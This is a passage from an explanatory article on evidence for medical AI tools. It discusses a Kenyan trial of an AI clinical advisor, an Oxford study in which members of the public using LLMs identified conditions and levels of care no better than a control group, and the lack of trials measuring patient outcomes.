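The earlier study may also have made the tool's effect harder to detect in the trial. It ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients at the same network four days later. During the earlier study, officers with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. If the trial randomized officers afresh, many in its control group would already have spent weeks learning from the tool.

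The trial shows that a panel's approval is a poor predictor of how much patients will benefit. The panel could still be right about the quality of the advice, because even excellent advice can prevent few failures in clinics where about 98% of patients avoid treatment failure without the tool.

### When patients ask for themselves

In the Kenyan studies, the model's advice went to a trained officer rather than directly to the patient. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied people using models on their own. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned some people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

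Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some left important details out of their questions, and others didn't use a correct suggestion from the model.

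A panel that read only the models' own answers would have missed this problem, because it arose in the conversation. All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and the study compared their decisions with answers doctors had agreed in advance, without measuring effects on health.

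### The shortage of outcome trials

Few studies have measured patient outcomes, and better documentation is easier to demonstrate. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan in which a model helped write medical notes, and the reported benefit was better documentation. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak in July 2026 that there is too little evidence to say that any of these tools makes patients healthier.

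Adam Rodman, the physician who uses OpenEvidence to check doses, doubts that this is the right test for such tools. He regards them as reference works and says nobody necessarily expects a reference work to affect outcomes. That is reasonable when a doctor is looking up a kidney limit, because checking the number against the label is quicker and more informative than a trial. It is less convincing for a tool like AI Consult, which comments on every visit and interrupts the officer when it disagrees.

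Future trials could be much smaller if they enrolled patients who are more likely to have poor outcomes. If 20% of patients had a poor outcome without the tool and 15% with it, the same formula gives a sample size of about 2,700, less than a third of the number in the Kenyan trial. However, the trial's results would apply only to patients at similar risk.
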